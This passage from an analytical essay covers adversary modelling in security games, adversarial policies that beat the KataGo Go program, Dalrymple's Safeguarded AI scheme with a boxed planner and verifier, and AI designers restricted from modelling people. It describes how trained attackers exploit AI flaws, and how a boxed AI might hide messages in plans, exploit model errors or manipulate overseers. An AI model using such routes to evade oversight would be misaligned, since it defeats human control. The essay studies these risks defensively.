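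MATCH doesn't predict which mistakes attackers will make or how often. But it uses the attackers' scores, so somebody has to judge what they value. People would have to give a restricted designer these scores as part of the threat model.

### Predicting which target people attack

In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) try to predict the mistakes. Their model, called SUQR (short for subjective utility quantal response), rates how attractive each target is:

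S = w₁x + w₂R + w₃P.

Here x is the probability that the target is guarded, R is the attacker's reward if it isn't, and P is his penalty if it is. In the model, he attacks each target with a probability proportional to e^S, so he is most likely to attack the most attractive targets but might attack any of them.

The researchers estimated the weights from 33 people who played ten games, as w₁ = −9.85, w₂ = 0.37 and w₃ = 0.15. Guarding a target ten percentage points more often therefore cuts its e^S by about 63 per cent, while an extra point of reward raises it by 45 per cent. The players seem to have used a rule in which avoiding the guards mattered most, which is cruder than multiplying each payoff by its probability, as a rational attacker would.

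With these weights, the best plan is to guard the large terminal about 65 per cent of the time. The model predicts that 13 per cent of attackers would still choose it.

| Plan | Large terminal guarded | Police average if small terminal attacked | Police average if large terminal attacked | Police average if SUQR is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a perfectly rational attacker | 60% | 2 | −2 | 0.87 |
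| SUQR | 65% | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.11 |
| MATCH | 70% | 1 | −1 | 0.90 |
| Worst case | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The SUQR plan does best if its prediction is right, but it does worse than MATCH if most attackers prefer the large terminal. The weights come from games with eight targets, so the last column is only an illustration.

### What happened when people played

Both groups of researchers used an online game based on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport, in which three guards protected eight targets. Each subject saw the scores and the exact probability that each target would be guarded, then chose one to attack. Most subjects were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, who earned more if they scored better.

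Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with an older method called BRQR, which is based on a model in which people usually choose targets with a higher expected score but make more mistakes when a mistake lowers their score only slightly. They had 363 people play 8,823 games. Over 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and BRQR in 6, with no significant difference in the other 52. BRQR's predictions failed to fit the subjects' choices in 83 of the 100. Relying on a bad prediction leaves some targets almost unguarded, because nobody is predicted to attack them. The researchers then re-estimated BRQR's model for 15 of the sets in which MATCH had won, and had new subjects play them. MATCH still did better in 8 of them, and BRQR in none.

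Nguyen and colleagues used a better model, SUQR, to reverse this result, which had seemed a good argument against predicting attackers at all. In their experiments, 547 people played 11,102 games. The researchers chose 22 sets of payoffs for which the methods recommended clearly different patrols. Patrols based on SUQR did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of these, and MATCH did significantly better in one.

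The advantage shrank when the players or the game changed. Against 27 current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit, SUQR won 6 sets and MATCH won 3. In a larger game with 24 targets and nine guards, played by online workers, SUQR won 8 and MATCH won 3. When the researchers re-estimated the weights from 388 choices in the larger game, SUQR won 11 and MATCH won 1. They had too little access to the intelligence experts to re-estimate the weights for them. The experts came closer to perfect rationality than the online workers, but SUQR still did better against the experts in all 22 sets than patrols designed for a perfectly rational attacker.

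MATCH also improved when the researchers gave it SUQR's measure of attractiveness and used the model to tune β. SUQR then won only 5 sets and the improved MATCH won 3. This suggests that most of the gain came from knowing how people choose rather than from the algorithm that used it.

These results probably exaggerate how much prediction matters in a typical game, because the researchers picked payoffs for which the methods disagreed. The subjects also had no reason to mislead the model. A real adversary who knew that the police were learning from his choices might attack an unimportant target several times to draw guards away from the one he wanted. Fitting SUQR to those attacks would produce wrong predictions, and noticing the trick would take strategic reasoning.

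### How much data prediction needs

*End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) reuses the data from these experiments to test how prediction depends on the number of training games, each with 30 to 45 recorded attacks. With two training games from the 24-target version, a conventional learned model barely beat a simple baseline. A model trained to produce good patrols, rather than accurate predictions, did considerably better. Even two games contain 60 to 90 attacks, while people designing a decisive technology would start with no recorded attacks.

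Real patrols provide limited evidence on whether modelling the adversary helps. Police at Los Angeles airport, the US Federal Air Marshals Service and the Coast Guard have used software based on Stackelberg games. But Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues note in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2013) that most of the deployed systems assumed perfectly rational attackers. Their use shows that agencies find randomised patrols practical, but not that predicting attackers' mistakes improves them. Attacks on airports are also so rare that several years without one would be weak evidence that either method works.

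Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fare evasion and crimes in protected forests could provide plenty of data. These would be fairer tests because the same offences happen repeatedly. But studying fare dodgers would probably reveal little about a government that wants to hide an AI project.

### How a superhuman Go program loses to a weak player

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, and capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself. Its neural network identifies promising moves and estimates who is winning. Before each move, KataGo also searches ahead through likely sequences of moves and replies. Programmers measure the amount of search in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo considers per move.

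KataGo uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies. This makes sense in practice games, where the opponent is a copy of KataGo, but it prepares the program mainly for opponents who play like KataGo.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position, so it didn't have to assume that KataGo chose moves the same way it did. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass and end the game early, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the same attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

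They trained another attacker against the repaired version, and it found a more serious flaw. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned this "cyclic attack" by studying the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

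More search made KataGo harder to beat but didn't fix the flaw. With 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. The attacker needed only 600 visits per move, and more visits didn't improve its results. Its search modelled KataGo as playing without search. This rough model was enough because KataGo's mistake was so large.

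### Repairs that worked until someone trained a new attacker

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker was winning almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the attacker started winning again with a slightly different ring of stones.

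*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type of network was causing the flaw. They also found a "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then can't take one back because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The table also includes a result for the December 2023 network from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of this work.

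| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
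| After nine rounds of training | Cyclic, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | Cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training | Cyclic, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds of training helped. The final defender beat all eight earlier attackers, and the new attacker almost always lost when the defender searched more. But each defender had learned to handle the rings it had seen, and attackers could still win by changing the ring's size, its position or the stones inside it. People find all these variations about equally easy to defend against.

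*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives a simple way to see why it matters how many attacks each repair stops. Suppose testers search 1,000 possible attacks by picking one at random each time. If each repair stops only the attack they found, they will need about 7,500 tries on average to stop all 1,000, because towards the end most tries turn up attacks they have already dealt with. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair stops a whole family, they will need about 29. KataGo's repairs seem to have been much closer to the first kind, although a beginner who understands rings is protected against a whole family of attacks.

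Tseng and colleagues still think that training against enough attacks might work, because defending against any single known attack takes little computing. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. They suggest finding attacks faster, or letting the defender keep learning while under attack. In the version they published in 2025, they again conclude that none of the three repairs withstood attackers who adapted to it.

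In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one after months of studying it, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. KataGo was limited to 20 seconds, enough for about 26,000 variations, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Shin seems to have won by playing well rather than by using the cyclic attack, so the match doesn't show whether the flaw remains. He remarked that KataGo takes no desperate risks even when it is behind. This may also result from how it models opponents, since a trap has little value if the opponent is assumed to reply excellently.

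### When prediction is worth having

Prediction helped in the patrol games because three guards couldn't protect all eight targets. A defender that can't stop every attack can use people's preferences among targets to decide where to accept more risk. If a design already withstands every countermeasure in the threat model, as the bridge with eleven cables does, prediction can only make it cheaper.

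The designer also doesn't have to make the prediction itself. SUQR has only three weights, which people could estimate from data and supply with the other requirements. A restricted designer could then use the formula to find the best patrol, much as engineers at a nuclear plant design for a given number of attackers without knowing how analysts chose it. The three weights would teach it very little about deceiving anyone. But it couldn't tell when they had gone out of date, and the results for the 24-target game suggest that even a change in the number of targets can make them outdated.

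Analysts would have to guess the weights for a decisive technology, and BRQR's record shows that a poor prediction can be worse than none. Worst-case search, or MATCH with people supplying the attackers' scores, seems safer until someone collects real data.

### What KataGo's flaw says about modelling opponents

KataGo considers an opponent's replies thousands of times per move, but this didn't make it robust. One objection is that it was modelling the wrong opponent, and that an AI that had expected strange players as well as copies of itself might have found the ring first. The defender trained for nine rounds against real attackers still lost to a new one, which partly answers this objection. But all the earlier attackers had descended from the original cyclic attacker. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might do better.

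A stronger objection is that KataGo lost because its worst-case search was incomplete. A perfect search would consider every legal reply to every move and would never lose a won position, whoever the opponent was. KataGo can't search that far, so it uses its network to evaluate the positions where the search stops, and the network gets rings of stones wrong. This is like the checker that misses a countermeasure and approves a bad design. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer a designer that models adversaries, but it doesn't show that a designer without such models would be any safer.

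The attacker gained from modelling its opponent, but the opponent was a neural network. The attacker modelled it by feeding in positions and reading off moves, and learned nothing about people. A restricted designer could test its own technology in the same way.

### From games to physical technology

Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this hard in Go, where the rules are fixed and only a few hundred moves are possible each turn, it will probably be harder in the open world. That seems right for technologies that rely on neural networks, such as a camera system that must recognise disguised shipments of chips. It is less convincing for a design that rests on a formula or on a physical limit such as the speed of light, which no attacker can be trained to exceed.

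The Go attackers also had an unusual amount of practice. The cyclic attacker trained for the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, playing against copies of KataGo that couldn't change in response. A state that owns thousands of restricted AI chips could practise on them similarly. A sensor network that exists in only one copy would be harder to practise against, but keeping copies from attackers doesn't give complete protection. With no further training, the cyclic attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and people who had learned the trick used it successfully against several others.

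Patrol games are limited in a different way, because each attacker chose from a fixed list of 8 or 24 targets. The experiments measure how well a model predicts choices among known options, so they provide little evidence of whether it could predict that someone will invent a new one, such as the smuggler's track through the forest.

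## Safeguarded AI and proofs that leave human behaviour open

The worst-case patrol plan gave the police the same average result whichever terminal an attacker chose, so they didn't have to predict his choice. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as davidad, has proposed the same approach for a much larger task, ending the acute risk period. A powerful AI would design the plan, and people would use it only if it came with a proof that it works however others respond, within limits written down in advance.

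Dalrymple described the scheme in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) and later renamed it Safeguarded AI. ARIA, the British research agency that commissioned the FlexHEG reports, has funded a programme under that name since 2024.

### From a world model to a plan with a proof

The scheme has roughly five steps:

1. People write a world model, a mathematical description of how the relevant parts of the world behave, with AI systems doing much of the drafting.
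2. Representatives of the people affected agree on a specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes.
3. A much more capable AI, confined to a secure computer, searches for a plan. Another program looks for ways each draft could go wrong, much like the search for a way round the police detectors.
4. A verifier accepts the plan only with a proof that it meets the specification, or with a guaranteed limit on the probability that it doesn't.
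5. People review the plan and decide whether to use it. It runs for a fixed time and then stops.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the general approach. An AI system is "guaranteed safe" if a verifier has used a world model and a specification to produce a quantitative guarantee about the system. The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where it can't be exact, allow too many possibilities rather than too few.

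Nobody knows exactly which model is right, so the guarantee can cover a whole set M of them:

Pₘ(d meets the specification) ≥ 0.98 for every m ∈ M,

where d is the plan and Pₘ is the probability according to model m. This has the same form as a requirement in robust optimisation, with possible models of the world in place of countermeasures.

The figure of 98 per cent comes from Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*. An AI told to make success as likely as possible could always improve its chances a little by gaining more power. If its score stops rising once success is 98 per cent likely, the AI has no reason to seek more.

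Dalrymple would have the specification rule out catastrophes and perhaps add a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, so it wouldn't have to describe everything people value. People would check the model and the specification carefully but might never understand the plan. This partly answers Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits, because a plan has to pass the verifier, and looking good to a human reviewer doesn't help it pass.

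### A range of behaviour instead of a prediction

The world model has to include people, since the plan affects them and some will resist it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and they note that such a model would itself be an AGI. They would instead give each person a set of possible behaviours and have the verifier check that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. The same world model can still describe sensors precisely.

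Suppose the plan is a network of sensors for finding secret AI data centres. Let e be the effort an owner puts into concealment, from 0 for none to 1 for everything he could possibly do. Chance matters too, since a sensor may break down or bad weather may hide the heat. Suppose that, with all this included, the network finds the data centre with probability

1 − 0.5e.

The model contains probabilities for faults and weather but only a range for e, and the network has to reach 98 per cent at the worst value of e in that range. The plan just passes if e is at most 0.04, because the worst case is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.98, but it fails if e can reach 1, because the worst case is then 0.5.

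A prediction of how owners will behave could give a very different answer. If analysts expected 99 owners in 100 to conceal nothing and one to do everything possible to hide his data centre, the average probability of detection would be 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995, well above the threshold. But that one owner is probably the one with a dangerous project, and the network would miss his data centre half the time.

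The limit on e is a threat model, so people have to justify it. To defend a limit of 0.04, analysts would need good evidence that owners can't or won't try harder. With a limit of 1, they wouldn't have to judge the owners' determination, though they would still have to work out what concealment is physically possible. The AI would also need to find a better network for a limit of 1. A network that finds the data centre with probability 1 − 0.02e would pass for every e up to 1, but concealment would have to be 25 times less effective against it.

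Dalrymple and colleagues also put the threat model in the world model. In their example of an AI that translates software from one programming language into another, the world model includes a statement of what an attacker can and can't do.

Leaving human behaviour open is also supposed to keep the AI from manipulating people. Dalrymple wants to penalise plans that make the world diverge from how it would develop without powerful AI. By itself, this rule might encourage the AI to control people so they behave as forecast. He argues that if the model is very uncertain about what people will do, the AI can best limit the divergence by not interfering with them. Presumably a plan couldn't rely on persuasion either. If it included a campaign asking the public to report hidden data centres, the worst case would be that nobody responded, so the campaign wouldn't help the plan reach 98 per cent.

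But the range can't include everything people are able to do. If it included refusing to switch the sensors on, or starting a nuclear war over something else, no plan would pass. The range has to be wide enough to contain what adversaries will actually do and narrow enough for some plan to succeed. A reader who summarised the scheme under Dalrymple's 2022 post thought that striking this balance between probabilities and worst cases was a large, hidden part of the work. If the balance is possible, he thought, a small example should be able to show it. According to this reader, Dalrymple agreed and said such a demonstration was on his list.

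### Drone software that withstood a red team

The scheme needs a computer that the planning AI can't break out of. As evidence that engineers can build one, Dalrymple cites High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). HACMS researchers rewrote the software of several vehicles, including a small four-rotor drone and an unmanned Boeing helicopter, and proved mathematically that important parts were free of certain flaws.

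Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe a threat model in which attackers knew the whole design, including all the source code, but had no physical access to the vehicles. The researchers also assumed that the hardware worked correctly. They concentrated on remote attacks because an attacker could use these against many vehicles at once.

A "red team" of professional hackers first had six weeks to attack the original vehicles. The hackers learned to take over the drone in flight and crash its operator's computer. The researchers then rewrote the drone's software and proved, among other things, that it would drop any message without valid credentials. The red team had another six weeks to attack the new version and couldn't break in.

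In the next, harder test, the drone also carried unverified camera software, separated from the critical software by seL4, an operating system core that its developers had proved correct. The red team started with administrator rights over the camera's part of the computer. During a flight, the team destroyed the camera software but couldn't break out of that part of the computer or disturb the flight controls.

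An AI confined to one part of a secure computer would be in a similar position, so this is evidence for Dalrymple's plan. But he goes too far in writing that HACMS demonstrated that an "unhackable" environment is possible. Six weeks of work by a human team is limited evidence about what a much more capable AI could do. The assumption about hardware is also a serious limitation, because the AI would run on that hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves mention that attackers have broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware.

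The proofs covered only some of the ways to defeat a drone. They showed that the motor controller would eventually act on any valid message that reached the drone, but radio jamming can keep messages from reaching it.

CompCert, a verified compiler that translates programs into machine instructions, shows the same pattern. A tester found bugs in an unverified part of CompCert and in its model of the hardware. He found none in the verified middle part after about six years of processor time, although every other compiler he tested had bugs in that part.

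Proofs also take a lot of work. Fisher and colleagues report that designing and writing seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of code took two person-years, while proving them correct took another 11 person-years and about 480,000 lines of proof. The US Air Force nevertheless plans to adopt the approach, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025).

### Whether anyone can model the physical world well enough

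The world's rules, unlike a program's, are not all written down. One commenter under Dalrymple's list doubts that anyone could check a plan against a realistic world model, because the model would have too many possible states. The verifier would have to lump similar states together and lose precision.

Dalrymple replies that the guarantee can become looser but stay correct. Suppose the verifier treats a thousand buildings as one, and the sensors' chance of finding a data centre ranges from 97 to 99 per cent across them. The verifier has to use 97, so the plan fails even if 99 is the right figure for every building that could hold a data centre. Smaller groups would give a tighter bound but take more computation.

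A plan that fails stays in the box, so Dalrymple expects an unsuccessful attempt to be disappointing but not disastrous. That is true of the plan itself, but the acute risk period would continue, and somebody else might build a dangerous AI. Dalrymple doesn't expect existing verification methods to scale well, and agrees that creating a suitable framework for world models is the hard part.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues more broadly that proofs apply to systems of symbols and never directly to the world. Engineers verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but this only ruled out certain errors in the program. It did not guarantee that every transistor would work or that the landing would succeed. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20 per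 cent of the risk to software.

Biology is harder still. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI that checks DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them and verifies that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Dickson thinks this would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the necessary advance to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

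A commenter on Dickson's post objects that the real proposals are much narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains both the narrow version and the broad one, and Dickson's criticism seems right about the broad one. The synthesiser looks feasible, but it would only check for pathogens on a fixed list, so an adversary could get past it by designing a new one.

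Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model just makes them explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for people to build adequate models. The first reply is persuasive, but the second is weaker, because an attacker has to understand only the part of the world his plan depends on, while the verifier's model has to cover every plan he might choose.

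They also suggest a way to allow for errors in the model. If a plan provably meets the specification according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the plan works for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With one step a day and an ε of 1 in 10,000, this comes to 98.2 per cent after six months and 96.4 per cent after a year, so a plan that must reach 98 per cent would need renewing about twice a year. The hard part is justifying ε, because an adversary may be able to cause a rare error on purpose, as the saboteur did with the bridge's cables.

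As a further precaution, Dalrymple and colleagues would monitor the system while it runs and switch to a backup if observations contradict the model. This works if the contradiction shows up before the damage is done, but a sensor network that misses a hidden data centre may detect nothing unusual.

### Persuasion and other harms that are hard to specify

Some catastrophes are hard to describe formally. One commenter under Dalrymple's list cites AI-powered propaganda that makes everyone effectively insane. To rule it out, the specification would have to distinguish manipulation from honest argument, and the commenter suspects this requires a complete account of human values or of good philosophical reasoning. Dickson has a similar difficulty with misinformation, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

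Dalrymple replies that his scheme avoids the accidental version of this problem. The AI in the box may argue only that its plan meets the specification, which involves no claims about what people should value. People settle those questions earlier, when they write the specification with help from AI assistants no smarter than themselves. The penalty for divergence and the open-ended model of human behaviour should steer the AI away from plans that use propaganda.

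The commenter asks how anyone would define divergence, since almost anything the AI does will have unpredictable effects on people later. This is a serious gap. If a plan puts sensors in 10,000 towns, residents will talk about them and some will vote differently. If those effects count as divergence, probably no useful plan can pass, but if they don't, the rule needs a way to tell them apart from the effects of propaganda, which was the original problem.

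Dalrymple concedes that the scheme doesn't prevent deliberate misuse. Someone could replace the open-ended model of people with a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language, and the resulting plan would probably include persuasion. He relies on worldwide limits on computing power, enforced by chip monitoring, to keep such people from running their own version.

### Dangerous capabilities inside the box

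Dalrymple writes that "dangerous capabilities will be required" to end the acute risk period, and that countries will have to negotiate the goals of any such plan. He would also limit the complexity of plans that leave the secure computer, so that the AI can't hide long messages in them.

Dalrymple limits what the AI's plan may assume about people, while Kumar and Garrabrant would limit what the AI knows about them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* takes no position on how developers should build the AI that does the planning, so that AI could understand people very well and still produce a plan with a valid proof.

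The AI's knowledge of people can't make the verified plan violate the specification if the world model is right, but an AI that understands people may be able to exploit a mistake in the model. The reader who summarised the 2022 post warned that whatever can find the plan also puts "adversarial pressure" on the theorem. The verifier would then have a problem like that of KataGo, whose flaw went unnoticed until someone trained a program to look for it.

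A much more limited AI could do part of the work. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one that learns only mathematics and computer science and interacts only with a proof checker. It would know little about the outside world, which they think would limit its potential to seek power. It could search for the proofs, but something else would still have to supply the world model and probably the plan.

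### The ARIA programme in 2026

ARIA originally wanted to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's output before anyone acts on it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann writes that timely international consensus on such a system has become less likely. The £59 million programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

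AI progress also changed the plan. ARIA had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI systems for the scheme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he had come to expect many of the necessary abilities to appear soon in general-purpose models. The money went instead to open-source tools that help AI systems write formal models and proofs.

ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical applications. It had thought that developers might not release high-risk AI openly, but this hypothesis proved false, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page. Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple is its technical adviser. Eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

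The new focus fits the evidence from HACMS, and useful results seem much more likely from verifying software than from modelling the whole world. But verified software wouldn't test the most unusual part of Dalrymple's scheme, a guarantee about the physical world that holds across a wide range of human behaviour. Ammann hopes to return to physical systems such as energy grids as the tools improve, but the programme is due to end in late 2027. She also lists as an open question whether the leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The tools are meant to work without blind trust in the AI, but she acknowledges that the AI's usefulness still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

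## Whether an AI designer can be kept ignorant of people

Unlike the planner in Dalrymple's scheme, a restricted designer has to stay ignorant of people while becoming an excellent engineer. Nobody has yet built such an AI to design anything as ambitious as a decisive technology, but researchers have described two versions.

### A whitelist of permitted minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called his version a "behaviorist genie". Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines a genie as an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. A behaviorist genie may model minds only in ways that a whitelist allows. The name refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who studied what people do without discussing what goes on in their heads. The whitelist would probably allow the patrol formula with three weights, because the formula predicts which target people attack without modeling what they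 think of the police.

According to Arbital, the whitelist might reduce the dangers of mind crime, manipulation of programmers, an AI improving itself, and an AI modeling distant, hostile superintelligences. The restriction therefore covers AI minds as well as human ones, so the designer couldn't model a hostile AI that might attack its technology.

One way to enforce the whitelist is to have the AI notice whenever a modelling problem is turning into a problem about minds, and switch to an approved model. It would have to notice every time, even when people only partly affect what it is modelling. For example, a city's electricity use rises at six because people come home and cook. A strict rule would forbid the AI from forecasting that use, while a loose one might let it work out a lot about the residents. The AI would also have to keep the rule in place if it rewrote its own code.

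The developers could instead build an AI that can't improve itself, using algorithms they understand, and require their approval before it models each subject. Never approving human psychology might then be enough. But Arbital warns that this takes constant vigilance, especially if the AI proposes a new subject involving people every second. At a minute per request, checking all 86,400 requests a day would take 180 reviewers working eight hours each. Each reviewer would handle 480 requests a shift and would probably miss some.

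The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied on Arbital that the idea probably isn't worth thinking about until people run out of more urgent problems. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, since only a very well-coordinated group or world would do so, and only after every more reasonable approach had failed. He also doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier. He wrote that if developers can control an AI only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble anyway.

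The objection about usefulness is weaker for a project that already has a large lead or the backing of an international agreement. The other objection seems right about an AI with dangerous goals. The restriction could still limit the damage such an AI does before anyone notices, though Arbital agrees that a behaviorist genie would require solutions to most other problems of AI control.

### An AI that studies only science

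*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a simpler version called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Its developers train it only on abstract STEM problems and use transparency tools, which show what a neural network is computing, to make sure it isn't modeling anything else. Hubinger judges the proposal by four criteria.

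A training objective is outer aligned if people would like an AI that perfectly pursued it. Hubinger thinks the objective of solving problems probably isn't, because the best possible problem-solver would have reasons to acquire things like computers and electricity. That could bring it into conflict with people even if it had never studied them.

Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that training produces an AI that pursues the objective it was trained on. Hubinger is unsure what would achieve this for STEM AI. Keeping its thoughts on science isn't quite enough, because it could create another model that thinks about other things. He suggests either preventing the AI from developing any goal-directed search of its own, or allowing only searches that judge an answer by a fixed standard instead of by its consequences. He hopes that either would be easier without human models, since modelling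 an agent makes an AI more likely to become one. The first option would be awkward for a restricted designer, because its work is largely worst-case search. Its developers could perhaps run that search in a separate program that they understand.

Training competitiveness is whether a team that is ahead could use this kind of training without losing its lead. Hubinger's answer depends on how hard science problems are for machine learning compared with, say, language. By 2020, machine learning had made good progress on proving theorems and predicting the shapes of proteins, but nobody knew how far that progress would go.

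To be performance competitive, the finished AI must be able to do what people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger considers this one of the biggest difficulties, because so many uses involve people. But he adds that nanotechnology or cures for major diseases could be worth more than anything other kinds of AI produce, and could give their owner a decisive advantage.

He also notes that STEM AI is the only one of the 11 proposals that couldn't help align later AIs, because that work involves thinking about people. STEM AI might therefore produce technology that makes dangerous AI easier to build without making AI any safer. This matters less if the technology ends the acute risk period. But an AI that can design tamper-resistant chips can probably also design faster ones, so its developers would have to be careful about what they ask for and what they publish.

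### What the requirements give away

Even an AI that has never read a novel may learn about people from its tasks. *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it. The physical world also contains information about people. A robot that finds an intact vase in a busy room could infer that people take care to walk around it.

Requirements for a decisive technology would be especially revealing, because a list of countermeasures describes what clever people might try. How much the designer learns depends on the wording. Suppose a door must withstand any force up to F. If people choose F from 1,000 possible values, the number conveys about 10 bits, and the designer can use it without wondering what pushes on the door. But if the door must hold for exactly ten minutes, a clever designer might notice that storms don't stop after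 ten minutes, and guess that someone is trying to get in and that help will arrive.

"Withstand an operator who fakes sensor readings" is much more informative. To understand it, the designer has to represent someone who knows the true reading, sends a different one and expects others to believe it, which is most of what lying involves.

People can often rewrite such a requirement. They could say that any two of five temperature sensors may report any value at any time. The designer can then use the middle reading. Suppose the honest sensors read 19, 20 and 21 degrees. If the operator makes the other two report 0, the readings in order are 0, 0, 19, 20 and 21, and the middle one is 19. If he makes them report 100, it is 21. With n sensors, of which at most k are false, the middle reading always lies within the range of the honest ones if

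n ≥ 2k + 1.

The designer can prove this without knowing what an operator is. Analysts still have to find out how many sensors one operator can reach, because adding a sixth sensor won't help if the operator controls all of them.

A long list of requirements reveals more than any single one. A capable AI could probably infer from the ten-minute door, the two false sensors and a few dozen similar requirements that it has opponents, and roughly what they can do. Models can learn from small traces scattered through their training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) recalls that GPT-2, a 2019 language model that OpenAI trained on English documents, picked up basic French from the occasional French phrase in them.

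Developers could hide the list by giving the designer only counterexamples, but over many rounds these would reveal much of it. They could also make the requirements broader than necessary, so that they reveal less about the adversary. This costs more, as it did when the police assumed that a smuggler could switch off any detector. The designer would still learn something, but mainly about the opponents' abilities, and an AI would need to know much more than that to manipulate its overseers.

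### What the AI loses without human feedback

Garrabrant and Shah's debate was partly about how an AI without human models would learn to reason. People can train an AI by judging only its results, such as whether a design works in a simulation, or by also judging the steps that led to those results. During the debate, Shah came to accept that judging the steps teaches an AI more about people. He suggested that it might give a physics AI ten times as much information about humans, a number he admitted to inventing. It would add only about 1 per cent for a marketing AI, which needs a lot of this information anyway.

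Without this feedback, an AI would have to discover good reasoning through something like evolution. Garrabrant acknowledged its thinking might then be alien and hard to check. He saw this as a different kind of risk from manipulation, and wanted researchers to work on reducing both because he wasn't satisfied with any existing approach. Shah thought learning to reason from people would usually be so much easier that this approach would prevail. He cited AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of an AI doing science without modeling humans, but he would have bet against training an AI to reason well about science in general that way.

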